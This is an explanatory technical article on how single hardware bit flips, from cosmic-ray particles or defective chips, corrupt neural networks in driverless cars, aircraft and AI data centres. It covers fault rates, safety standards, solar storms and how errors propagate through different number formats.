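# Single hardware faults in autonomous AI systems at critical moments

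## How a hardware fault becomes an accident

A computer stores everything it works with as bits, each a 0 or a 1, including its program, the images from its cameras and the millions of numbers that make up a neural network. Sometimes a hardware fault changes a bit without any instruction from the program. A particle from space can cause this, and so can a circuit weakened by age or poor manufacture. On an office computer, the change usually has no effect or causes a crash and a restart. The consequences can be more serious in an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that acts without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft under automatic control, and software agents with permission to delete files or send money.

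Engineers have worked on this problem for decades under the name dependable computing, mostly for conventional programs. Neural networks complicate it. They use a lot of memory, and their output is probabilistic even when the hardware is working correctly, as Rech (2022) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*. There is often no exact right answer to compare a suspect result with.

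### Fault, error, failure

In this field, a fault is the physical cause, an error is the wrong value it leaves in the machine, and a failure is wrong behaviour seen from outside. This scheme owes much to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define an error as a part of the system's state that *may* lead to a failure and stress that many errors never do. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the car industry's functional-safety standard ISO 26262, has the same three steps. Usage elsewhere is looser, and many papers use "soft error" for both the particle strike and the wrong bit.

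In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested a research driving system called Learning by Cheating on a simulated car. Its neural network takes in a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and puts out five waypoints, which are points on the road for the car to pass through. Suppose a particle strikes the memory chip that holds the network's weights, the 21 million numbers it acquired in training, and changes one of them. The strike is the fault, and the wrong value is the error. If the weight belongs to the part of the network that handles left turns, the error has no effect until the car turns left. Then one of the five waypoints is wrong, which is a failure of the network. The controller fits a curve through all five points and steers the car along it, which takes the car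 too wide and into a wall.

Schmedding and colleagues saw this crash after corrupting a weight in the left-turn branch. They chose the weight deliberately, and most of their runs flipped two bits rather than one, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often such a crash would occur.

Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. The wrong waypoint is a failure of the network but a fault for the controller that receives it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the guideline volume of the same standard, gives the general rule that failures of a component are faults at the level of the vehicle system. A check at any of these boundaries could therefore stop the chain.

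Whether a failure causes harm depends on circumstances outside the computer. Under the ISO guidelines, only some vehicle failures count as hazards, and a hazard leads to an accident only if people are exposed to it and cannot control the outcome. The guidelines give the example of a car that jerks as it starts to cross an intersection, but the same jerk in an empty car park would hurt nobody.

There is little evidence that a flipped bit has caused a real road accident. Schmedding and colleagues write that transient faults "have already contributed to vehicle crashes", but they cite only a 2013 trade-press article about a Toyota case.

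### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

A transient fault, usually caused by a particle strike or electrical noise, passes without lasting damage to the circuit. An intermittent fault comes and goes. *CHAOS* (2026), which describes a tool for simulating hardware faults, gives the example of a loose solder joint that corrupts data only at certain temperatures or voltages. *ITHICA* (2026), on defective processors, lists manufacturing defects, wear with age and design bugs among permanent faults. A manufacturing defect affects each chip differently, while a design bug affects most or all chips in a batch, so a spare of the same type may well have the same bug.

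"Transient" describes the cause of a fault, not how long the wrong value lasts. A flipped bit stays in memory until a new value overwrites it, which is the remedy that the chip maker Infineon gives for transient errors. How soon that happens depends on what the bit is used for. According to Rech, object detection in a moving car runs at 40 frames per second or more, so a wrong pixel in a camera image lasts about 25 milliseconds or less before the next image replaces it.

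A bit flip in a weight persists because the program loads the weights once and afterwards only reads them. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in driver-assistance software, where a transient flip leaves a corrupted parameter in place from frame to frame. At 40 frames per second, the damaged network processes 2,400 consecutive images in one minute of driving. After a transient flip, reloading the weights from an intact copy fully corrects the error, and a technician who tests the chip the next day will find no fault. If the memory cell has a permanent fault, the reloaded value will be corrupted again.

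### What can become of a wrong bit

An error can end in five ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The error disappears before it affects the output | A new camera image overwrites a wrong pixel |
| Detected and corrected | Hardware finds the wrong bit and restores it | Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits stored for this purpose, repairs a weight |
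| Detected, not correctable | Hardware reports a wrong value but has too little information to repair it | Two bits in the same stretch of memory are wrong, and the computer must reload the data or stop |
| Crash | The program stops or hangs | The driving software no longer sends commands |
| Silent data corruption | The program carries on with a wrong result, and no mechanism reports it | The network puts out a misplaced waypoint |

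According to Avižienis and colleagues, an error can be masked because the system never needs the part of its state that holds the error, or because new data overwrites it. In the driving model from Learning by Cheating, a wrong weight in the right-turn branch has no effect as long as the car makes no right turns, but the error remains, and the model will use that weight at the first right turn.

Whether a bit flip causes a crash or an unnoticed wrong answer depends partly on what the bit encoded. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus, interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *The One Bit Problem That Can Break a System*, explains that a flip that turns "13 + 0" into "13 + 1" may have little effect, but one that changes the instruction, producing "13 ÷ 0", causes a serious problem for the program.

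The rest of the machine can detect a crash and react to it, but silent data corruption produces no signal to react to. *PHOENIX* (2026), on hardware errors in language model training, points out that users notice neither masked errors nor silent corruptions. Meta (2024), which runs AI models in its data centres, describes silent corruptions as increasingly common and hard to detect.

Only some silent corruptions are dangerous. Rech separates tolerable errors, which shift a detected object by a few millimetres, from critical ones, in which the network misses an object or reports one that does not exist, such as an elephant in front of the car. The number of silent corruptions is therefore an upper limit on the number of dangerous ones and can be much higher.

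### The control loop and its memory

Autonomous machines run a loop of sensing, perceiving, planning and acting. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models, is a convenient example because it is open source and researchers can inspect it. Schmedding and colleagues describe its parts.

Cameras and other sensors write their readings into memory. A neural network called Supercombo turns the readings into lane lines, road edges, the position of the vehicle ahead and a proposed path. Planners use these to work out steering and speed, a controller converts the plan into commands, and the car's internal data network carries the commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The sensors then record a slightly different scene as the car moves, and the loop repeats.

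Every stage uses memory, but some data stays there much longer than other data. Sensor readings and the network's intermediate results last for about one pass. Supercombo's weights stay in main memory for the whole drive. They consist of 5.8 million 32-bit numbers, or about 186 million bits that a fault could flip. The network also has a recurrent state, a set of values that it outputs with each frame and takes as input with the next. An error in this state can persist after the frame that produced it, even if every weight is correct.

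The loop can correct some errors. One bad frame turns the wheel slightly for a few hundredths of a second, and the command from the next good frame turns it back. The loop can't recover from a damaged weight this way, because every pass can repeat the error. Researchers therefore prefer to inject faults while the whole loop is running. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a setup that does this. It flips bits in the registers of the driving computer's processors (the small stores that hold the values in use) and lets the errors spread through later calculations.

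Graphics chips run thousands of calculations at once, and Rech warns that a single fault in the scheduler, the unit that assigns the work, is likely to disturb all of them. One corrupted pixel probably won't stop the system from detecting objects, but a whole patch of them may.

### Critical moments

A critical moment is a period in which nothing can correct a wrong action before harm occurs. This requires both that the action is irreversible or causes harm quickly, and that detection and recovery together take longer than the time left.

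Firing an airbag is irreversible, so any protection against a fault has to work before it fires. In the ISO guidelines' example, the airbag has two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits, and the charge ignites only if both circuits close. A software agent about to delete the only copy of a file also needs protection beforehand, though it may have hours before it must act.

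For harm that comes quickly, car engineers use the fault-tolerant time interval: the longest time a fault may persist before it can cause a hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the ISO definition, the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. A protective mechanism is fast enough if

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

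Suppose a steering error accelerates a car sideways at 2 metres per second squared. If the car is 0.9 metres from the lane line, it reaches the line after about 0.95 seconds (the square root of twice the distance divided by the acceleration). Suppose also that a self-test runs every 100 milliseconds and has to fail three times before the system reacts, a common precaution against false alarms. Detection then takes up to 300 milliseconds. If steering back takes another 200 milliseconds, the car stays in its lane. In a narrow lane through roadworks, with the car 10 centimetres from the line, the same fault pushes it across after 0.32 seconds, before the same protection has finished reacting, so only this second situation is a critical moment.

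The interval is partly subjective. Engineers can record when a fault occurs, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. The inequality also assumes that the fault is detected. A silent corruption has no detection time, so a design can meet its interval for every fault it detects and still be exposed to the ones it misses.

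Zhao and colleagues used OpenPilot in a simulator to test how much the timing of a fault matters. One of their rules treats acceleration as unsafe when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and its headway, the gap divided by its own speed, is below a threshold such as 2.5 seconds, or about 39 metres at 35 miles per hour. They searched the network for especially damaging pairs of bits and flipped them either at a random time or when a rule of this kind applied. Compared with random timing, rule-based timing raised collisions with the vehicle ahead from 21.5% to 24.5% of runs and cut the average time to a hazard from 6.5 seconds to 3.6. Randomly chosen pairs of bits caused no collisions with either timing.

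In this experiment, the choice of bit mattered far more than the choice of moment. But the "random" times all fell in a stretch of the drive when speed was high and the gap was shrinking, so the experiment compared only risky moments with each other. It probably understates how much timing matters over an ordinary journey.

### When stopping is not enough

A warehouse robot parked at its charger can respond to any fault by cutting power to its motors, because it is already stationary. It can therefore be fail-safe, which means that it stops in a safe state after a fault. An aircraft in flight needs its flight controls until it lands, so it has to be fail-operational, which means that it continues its task after a fault. It also has to continue on correct values, as two airliners showed when they pitched down in flight after computer malfunctions.

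Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fail-stop systems, which fail only by halting, from fail-safe systems, which fail only in minor ways. If an aircraft's only flight-control computer shut itself off at the first sign of trouble, it would be fail-stop but not fail-safe, because the aircraft would be lost.

When an automated car can no longer drive normally, regulations require a minimal risk manoeuvre, typically a stop in the lane or on the shoulder, which ends in a "minimal risk condition". In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list hardware faults among nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, and they caution that the resulting state is only the least risky one available and may not be safe. A car that stops in the fast lane has still met the requirement. The manoeuvre might also cause a collision, according to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*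 (2026).

Stopping also takes time, during which the brakes, the steering and some of the perception have to work. ISO calls this emergency operation, a time-limited mode for when a system cannot reach a safe state directly or soon enough. Even a car designed only to stop must therefore be fail-operational for some seconds. Other designs keep driving at reduced performance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) calls this fail-degraded, provided that the car remains in a safe state. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) connects this choice to the hardware, because a car that has to keep driving after a fault needs different capabilities from one that only has to stop.

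When a human driver is present, handing over control is the simplest way to avoid an accident. In tests by Schmedding and colleagues, OpenPilot returned control to the driver in 21.4% of runs with randomly placed faults, and 0.1% of runs ended in an accident. Learning by Cheating has no driver to take over and no safety checks, and 5.9% of its runs ended in an accident. The two systems also differ in many other ways, and the study counts a handover as a success without testing whether a real driver would have been ready.

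Once the car has stopped, somebody has to decide whether it may drive again. Kröger and Brettin cite the European rule that the vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. The rule is hard to apply to transient faults, because a self-check after a restart may find nothing wrong whether the fault was transient or came from a cracked solder joint that will open again when the computer warms up.

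## How memory bits flip and how often

Particle strikes and weak circuits can cause the same bit error, but at very different rates. Physicists can calculate the rate of strikes from the radiation around a chip. Evidence about weak circuits comes from records kept by companies and universities that run thousands of chips.

### How a particle flips a bit

Cosmic rays, mostly fast protons from outside the solar system, hit the upper atmosphere and break up the nuclei of air atoms. The debris includes neutrons, which have no electric charge and so pass easily through roofs, aircraft skins and usually the chip as well. Occasionally one flips a bit:

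1. The neutron hits a silicon nucleus in the chip, and the nucleus recoils or breaks apart.
2. The fragments carry electric charge. They knock electrons loose along their path and leave a dense track of free electrons and "holes", the gaps where the electrons were.
3. The electric field in a nearby transistor pulls in part of this charge before the electrons and holes can recombine, which causes a brief pulse of current.
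4. If the pulse delivers enough charge, the memory cell switches to the opposite value.

Traces of uranium and thorium in a chip's packaging and solder emit alpha particles, which free electrons directly because they are charged. They travel only a few hundredths of a millimetre in silicon, so manufacturers can limit them by using purer materials. Neutrons are much harder to keep out, because a useful shield would need metres of concrete.

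A memory cell's critical charge is the smallest charge that flips it, roughly the capacitance of the cell's storage point multiplied by its voltage. With 1 femtofarad and 0.7 volts, plausible values for a modern on-chip cell, the critical charge is 0.7 femtocoulombs, or about 4,400 electrons. A fragment that loses 1 million electronvolts in silicon frees about 280,000 electrons, and collecting 2% of them is enough to flip the cell.

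Smaller transistors have a lower critical charge, but they are also smaller targets. For years the reduction in target size had the larger effect. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of data centres in orbit, notes that sensitivity fell over successive chip generations but that this trend stops at the 5-nanometre generation. Small cells also respond to more kinds of particle. *Extreme Atmospheric Radiation Environments & Single Event Effects* (Dyer, 2018) reports that protons, electrons and muons become important below 65 nanometres because they can free enough charge without hitting a nucleus.

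### SRAM, registers, DRAM and stacked memory

Static memory (SRAM) sits on the processor chip and holds data that the processor will soon need. A typical cell contains two small circuits that each keep the other in its current state. If a particle strike lowers the voltage on one side far enough, the other side switches too, and the cell then holds the wrong value. Registers work in a similar way, but new values replace their contents within nanoseconds, so a wrong bit either disappears quickly or goes straight into a calculation. Designers often protect large blocks of SRAM with an error-correcting code, but they rarely do so for the registers scattered among the arithmetic circuits.

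Main memory is usually dynamic memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip reads and rewrites every cell many times a second. This refresh doesn't repair errors, because if a cell has already lost too much charge, the chip reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength.

AI chips often use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips joined by vertical wires. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares two large sets of error records. ByteDance's 100,000 servers with ordinary DDR4 memory had 0.07 errors per memory device per month over eight months. Huawei's 15,000 AI accelerators with HBM2, an older generation of stacked memory, had 35 errors per device per month over two years. Ko and colleagues attribute this gap of about 500-fold to manufacturing defects, heat and mechanical stress in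 the stacks. The gap probably overstates the difference in the number of faults, because one permanently bad cell produces an error each time the processor reads it, and AI accelerators read their memory very often.

HBM3, the next generation, has error correction inside each memory chip that can repair 16 bits at once, but one failing driver circuit can corrupt 32.

Describing an error as "one wrong bit" is often a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulation in which researchers placed faults in the logic circuits of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). When a fault flipped bits in the result, it usually flipped more than one.

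### Wrong bits without a particle

Inside a processor, each signal has to reach the next register before the clock ticks. If it arrives late, the register captures the old value. Low voltage, heat and age all slow transistors. Low voltage also reduces the critical charge, so the chip becomes more vulnerable to particles.

Designers leave a timing margin to allow for slower transistors, but a wide margin makes a chip slower or increases its power use. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*, Evelyn Landman of proteanTecs, a company that sells on-chip monitors, blames silent errors on defects that testing missed and margins too small to allow for ageing. She adds that the chips supplying power and clock signals age too.

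Two reports in 2021 drew wide attention to processors that occasionally miscalculate. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., Google) reported a few defective cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., Meta) traced missing data to a single core. When that core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the decimals, it returned 0 instead of 156, though it got many similar calculations right. The software used the result as a file size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it.

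Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from radiation. Neither figure is tied to a period of time, so they show how many devices are affected, not how often an affected device errs. Alibaba reported a lower share, 361 defective parts per million, according to Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*. The Meta and Alibaba figures for silent data corruption both exceed manufacturers' targets, which the blog Computer Architecture Today gives as 100 defective parts per million for commercial chips and close to zero for cars. Both figures come from data centres, so they don't show whether automotive chips meet their stricter target.

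*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from a large cluster that trains language models, and reports that the industry's standard tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. A count based on those tests could therefore be less than half the true number.

### From one bit to a fleet

Engineers give failure rates in FIT, which stands for failures in time and means failures per billion hours of operation. In memory data, the "failure" is often just a flipped bit, even if nothing outside the chip goes wrong. The rate for particle strikes is

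upsets per hour = particle flux × cross-section per bit × number of bits.

The flux is the number of particles that cross a square centimetre each hour. The cross-section is the bit's effective target area, which engineers measure by putting the chip in a particle beam. This area is far smaller than the cell, because most neutrons pass through without hitting anything.

Dyer's 2018 paper uses an SRAM with a cross-section of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit. The usual reference flux, for New York at sea level, is about 13 fast neutrons per square centimetre per hour. Multiplying the two gives 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ upsets per bit per hour, or 650 FIT per million bits.

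A chip with 100 million bits of this memory has a rate of 65,000 FIT, or one upset every 1.8 years. In a fleet of 10,000 cars with one such chip each, an upset occurs about every 90 minutes, or 16 times a day, though the owner of any one car might never notice a problem.

This arithmetic works for particle strikes because they hit all chips of a type at about the same rate. It can mislead for defects. If one chip in a thousand has one error a day and the rest have none, the average is about 42,000 FIT per chip, close to the SRAM example. But only drivers with a bad chip face this risk, and they face it on every trip.

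### Altitude and solar storms

The atmosphere absorbs most of the neutrons before they reach the ground. A gigabyte of Dyer's SRAM would have one upset every eight days at sea level and about 2.5 per hour at 40,000 feet on a polar route, nearly 500 times the rate.

Flight records fit this estimate. In *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, Dyer, Ryden and colleagues cite a 1996 Saab experiment in which 4 million bits of SRAM had one upset every 200 flight hours, equivalent to about 10 per hour per gigabyte. About 2% of the upsets affected several bits. They also describe an autopilot that had a fault every 200 flight hours until its makers changed the design. Those faults were more frequent at higher altitudes and latitudes, where cosmic radiation is stronger, which is much better evidence that particles caused them than the lack of any other explanation.

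The Sun occasionally adds its own particles. In August 2026 Lei, Dyer and Ryden of the University of Surrey published a study of extreme events, based largely on the storm of 23 February 1956, the strongest that instruments have recorded. According to the University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026), upsets could rise from a few per hour to thousands. The summary doesn't give the amount of memory, but the numbers match the Surrey team's proposed warning scale, which is per gigabyte. The scale's rates for high-latitude flight at 40,000 feet are:

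| Level | Upsets per gigabyte per hour | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 13 | Once a year |
| Moderate | 42 | Once in 3 years |
| Strong | 418 | Once in 12 years |
| Severe | 2,087 | Once in 30 years |
| Extreme (as in 1956) | 4,176 | Once in 50 to 70 years |

The team calculated the 1956 upsets from ground-level neutron counts and a model of the atmosphere, because nobody measured upsets at the time. The result depends heavily on the memory chip. Dyer's 2018 calculation for the same storm gave 2,520 upsets instead of 4,176, and he notes that some devices are ten times as sensitive. The rates are therefore best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

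A storm on 11 November 2025 let the team check the model with balloon-borne sensors. Radiation at 40,000 feet briefly reached almost ten times its normal level, according to the University of Surrey's *World-first UK space weather probes capture biggest solar radiation spike* (2025), and the team estimates a peak of about 60 upsets per hour per gigabyte. The storm was only about 2% of the size of the 1956 storm. It came 12 days after an Airbus A320 pitched down over the United States, so it can't have caused that event. Whether radiation played a role in the event is disputed.

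The Surrey scale puts the upset rate at ground level during an extreme storm at 2.7 per gigabyte per hour, several hundred times the normal sea-level rate. Driverless cars would therefore be exposed as well as aircraft.

Aircraft can reduce their exposure by flying lower or further from the poles. In Dyer's model of the 1956 storm, descending from 40,000 to 20,000 feet at 80 degrees north cuts the neutron flux 15-fold. Staying at 40,000 feet but flying at 51 degrees north instead of 80 cuts it 18-fold, although a simultaneous disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field could remove most of this benefit.

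All of this requires advance warning. The 1956 storm reached its peak within 15 minutes at one British station, and a later analysis of other instruments put the rise at 48 seconds. Dyer, Ryden and colleagues point out that the international aviation warning service issued no radiation advisories during the November 2025 storm. Current alerts also produce at least ten false alarms for each real one, according to a notice from the Surrey team on the science news service AlphaGalileo (2026). Yet a proposed memorandum from the European aviation regulator, EASA, covers only normal radiation and assumes that airlines will have some notice of solar flares.

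### AI chips in particle beams

A particle beam delivers years' worth of radiation in minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put Google's Trillium TPU, a chip built for neural networks, in a proton beam while it ran the type of network used in language models. They saw one silent data corruption for every 14 to 20 rad (a unit of radiation dose). The chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) averaged one error per 44 rad that its error-correcting code could detect but not repair, based on 203 such errors. The silent corruptions came mainly from the processor's logic and SRAM.

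In the orbit that Google is considering, a shielded chip would receive about 150 rad a year, enough to cause about nine silent corruptions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this probably acceptable for running a trained model, since at one answer per second, about one answer in 3 million would be wrong. For a machine in a control loop, the rate per hour matters more than the rate per answer.

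The study gives no rate for use on the ground, but its data allow a rough estimate. The whole chip's cross-section for silent corruption is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres. If sea-level neutrons have the same effect as the beam's protons, the rate is about 100 FIT, or one silent corruption per chip about every 1,200 years. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, that is one every four days. At 40,000 feet on a polar route, a single chip would have one roughly every 20,000 hours.

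In earlier neutron tests, Rech and his team ran an object-detection network on a GPU and saw about ten times as many silent corruptions with memory error correction off as with it on, but most of the extra ones were harmless. Rech reports that with error correction on, most of the remaining corruptions came from faults in logic circuits and changed what the network detected.

A wrong value can also persist without any sign of trouble. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), researchers irradiated a small computer while it sorted images into ten classes. In one of nine disruptions, it returned the same wrong class for 39 images in a row, at normal speed. The system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. All nine disruptions occurred with a wide beam that also covered the external memory and other parts of the board,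 and none with a narrow beam centred on the processor. This suggests the fault was in a part outside the processor, but the test didn't identify which one.

### Error logs from data centres

Field logs include errors from every cause, including defects and ageing, but only those that the hardware reports. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counts uncorrectable memory errors over 11.7 million GPU hours on Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois with 448 Nvidia A100 GPUs and 608 newer H100s.

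The A100s had 34 errors in 9.6 million hours, or one per 283,000 hours. The H100s had 24 in 2.1 million hours, or one per 89,000, about three times the A100s' rate. Most of this difference is due to memory size, because each H100 has 96 gigabytes and each A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's average time between errors was 24% shorter, which could be chance with so few errors. Cui and colleagues suggest that the H100's lower signalling voltage may also contribute, as may its larger number of memory stacks, which makes heat harder to remove, but they did not test this.

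Of the 34 errors that the A100 log lists as uncorrectable, 33 were each a series of single-bit errors at one memory location. Random particles would almost never hit the same place repeatedly, so weak memory cells are a much better explanation. The H100s had 17 double-bit errors and 7 of these repeated single-bit errors. The operators replaced two H100s for memory errors within 146 days, which again suggests permanent damage.

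Meta's training run for its Llama 3 language model provides a larger sample. Ko and colleagues cite 72 interruptions from uncorrectable HBM3 errors on 16,384 H100s in 54 days, or one every 18 hours. That is one per 295,000 GPU hours, about a third of the rate on Delta's H100s. However, Meta counted stopped jobs while Cui and colleagues counted errors in system logs, so the two counts are not equivalent.

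Particles probably cause few of the uncorrectable HBM errors in the logs. Google's beam result, scaled to sea level as before, gives about 40 FIT for such errors, while the logged rate is 3,400 to 11,300 FIT. The chips and memory sizes differ, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of about a hundredfold.

### What the standards allow

For cars, ISO 26262 grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the highest level. A sudden unwanted steering movement at speed would typically be ASIL D. For ASIL D, the standard sets a target of fewer than 10 FIT for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not steer without a command". The target covers all the hardware involved in meeting that goal, including sensors and power supplies, and counts only the dangerous failures that get past the protections.

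In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable". Regulators' guidance defines this as an average of no more than one failure per billion flight hours, numerically equal to 1 FIT. This limit applies separately to each type of catastrophic failure. Regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

| Figure | What it counts | Rate in FIT |
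|---|---|---|
| Dyer's SRAM at sea level, 100 million bits | Every flipped bit, harmful or not | 65,000 per chip |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 | Uncorrectable memory errors, reported by the hardware | 11,300 per GPU |
| Cui and colleagues, A100 | The same | 3,500 per GPU |
| Llama 3 training, H100 | Interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors | 3,400 per GPU |
| Google's TPU, beam result scaled to sea level | Silent corruptions of a neural network's output | About 100 per chip |
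| ASIL D target | Dangerous failures left after protection | Under 10 per safety goal |
| Civil aviation limit | Catastrophic failures | 1 per type of failure |

The TPU has the lowest measured rate in the table but may be the hardest to bring within the limits, because nothing reports its silent corruptions. If a car used such a chip for steering, at least nine in ten of these corruptions would have to be harmless or caught by some other check, and the remaining tenth could still use up the entire ASIL D allowance. GPU memory errors are far more frequent, but the hardware reports them, so they count against the target only if the car fails to respond safely, for example because it can't stop in time.

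The aviation limit is an average over flight hours, so solar storms barely affect it. A storm like the one in 1956 multiplies the upset rate at 40,000 feet by about 1,000. If such a storm lasts two hours and occurs once in 60 years, it adds only about 0.4% to the long-term number of upsets, so an aircraft computer could meet its average limit with almost no allowance for storms. But those upsets would all occur within the same two hours and could affect several computers on the same aircraft.

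## What one wrong bit does inside a neural network

Most wrong bits in a neural network have no visible effect. Researchers measure this by fault injection, in which they flip a bit in a running network and compare the output with the correct one. In studies of networks that interpret images, roughly 0.1% to 4% of random flips changed the output. Whether a flip matters depends largely on how much it changes the stored number, which depends on the number format.

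### What a flip does to a number

Most injection studies use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent code − 127).

The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent code is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these eight bits flips, the code becomes 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A flip in the last fraction bit changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006.

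| Format | Correct value | Flipped bit | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 16-bit half precision | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer | 5 | Sign bit | −123 |
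| 8-bit integer | 5 | Last bit | 4 |

Trained weights are mostly well below 1, and the top exponent bit of any number below 1 is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. In numbers of 2 or more, the bit is already 1, so a flip shrinks the number to almost nothing. Flipping the bit in a number between 1 and 2 produces infinity or NaN ("not a number").

The harm from flipping a given bit depends on the number it belongs to. In *TreeFI* (2026), Bires, Traiola and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit 65,536 times in one layer of a small image classifier. The classifier's accuracy barely changed for some ranges of the original value and dropped sharply for others. If a flip shrinks a value to zero, a long sum loses one term, but if it makes the value enormous, that value outweighs all the other terms.

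A shorter number format limits the damage from a flipped bit only if it also has a smaller range. Half precision has only five exponent bits, so the worst flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536. But bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in AI chips, keeps all eight exponent bits, so a flip can still turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, compared several number formats on a simulated chip. Their 2025 retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, reports that the choice of format mattered more than the choice of network. A 32-bit format with 21 bits for the whole-number part, which allows values up to about 2 million, had 260 times as many silent corruptions as one with 5 such bits, which allows values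 up to 32. The retrospective's summary calls these floating-point formats, but the bit counts match the fixed-point formats in its list of test conditions.

Many robots store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and power. The network multiplies each integer by a scale, which a group of weights shares. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 5 stands for a weight of 0.05. If its sign bit flips, 00000101 becomes 10000101, which stands for −123 in the usual encoding of negative numbers, and the weight becomes −1.23. The error is large but bounded, because flipping one bit changes an 8-bit integer by at most 128.

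*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference in a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. With weights in bfloat16, flipping the top exponent bit of one large weight changed the robot's commanded action by 38% of its typical size, and ten or more random flips produced NaN. With 8-bit integer weights, 300 random flips changed the action by about 0.5%. Not every integer weight is safe, however, because 300 random flips reach very few of the model's roughly 7 billion weights, and a deliberate search found a handful of bits that were enough to disable the robot.

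Integers don't fully protect a network from bit flips. A flip in a scale corrupts every weight that shares it, and Gao and colleagues left the scales intact. Chips also add up the products of 8-bit numbers in wider registers. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied 24-bit registers, where a flip in the second-highest bit changes a sum by about 4.2 million, though no single product can exceed 16,384.

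### How an error spreads or disappears

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose a neuron has inputs 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Its output is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4. If the weights are in half precision and the top exponent bit of the first one flips, the output becomes about 32,768. Every neuron in the next layer that receives this value multiplies it by another weight, and the product is usually much larger than the neuron's other weighted inputs.

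The error disappears if the first input is 0, which is common because ReLU produces many zeros. It also disappears if the first weight is −0.5 instead of 0.5. The correct sum is then −0.6 and the wrong one is about −32,768, and ReLU turns both into 0.

Many image networks shrink the data between layers with max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, often four. If an error makes a value too small, max pooling usually discards it, but a value made far too large, which is a worse error, always gets through. A classifier then reports the category with the highest score, so an error that changes the scores but not which one is highest doesn't affect the answer.

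Normalisation, which rescales a group of values to a standard size, can contain an error or spread it. Li and colleagues found that it helped contain errors in AlexNet and CaffeNet, two early image classifiers. Faults in the early layers, which are followed by normalisation, changed the answer less often than faults in later layers. In NiN, a classifier without normalisation, the position of the fault made little difference.

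Xie and colleagues found the opposite in a language model that plans tasks for a game-playing agent. An error before a normalisation step shifted the mean of the values from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorted the normalised values as well.

Normalisation can shrink an error while spreading its damage to other values. A standard form subtracts the group's mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation. If a fault makes one of 100 values enormous, its normalised value is only about 10, however large the error was. But the other 99 values all come out at about −0.1, which wipes out the differences between them and the information those differences carried.

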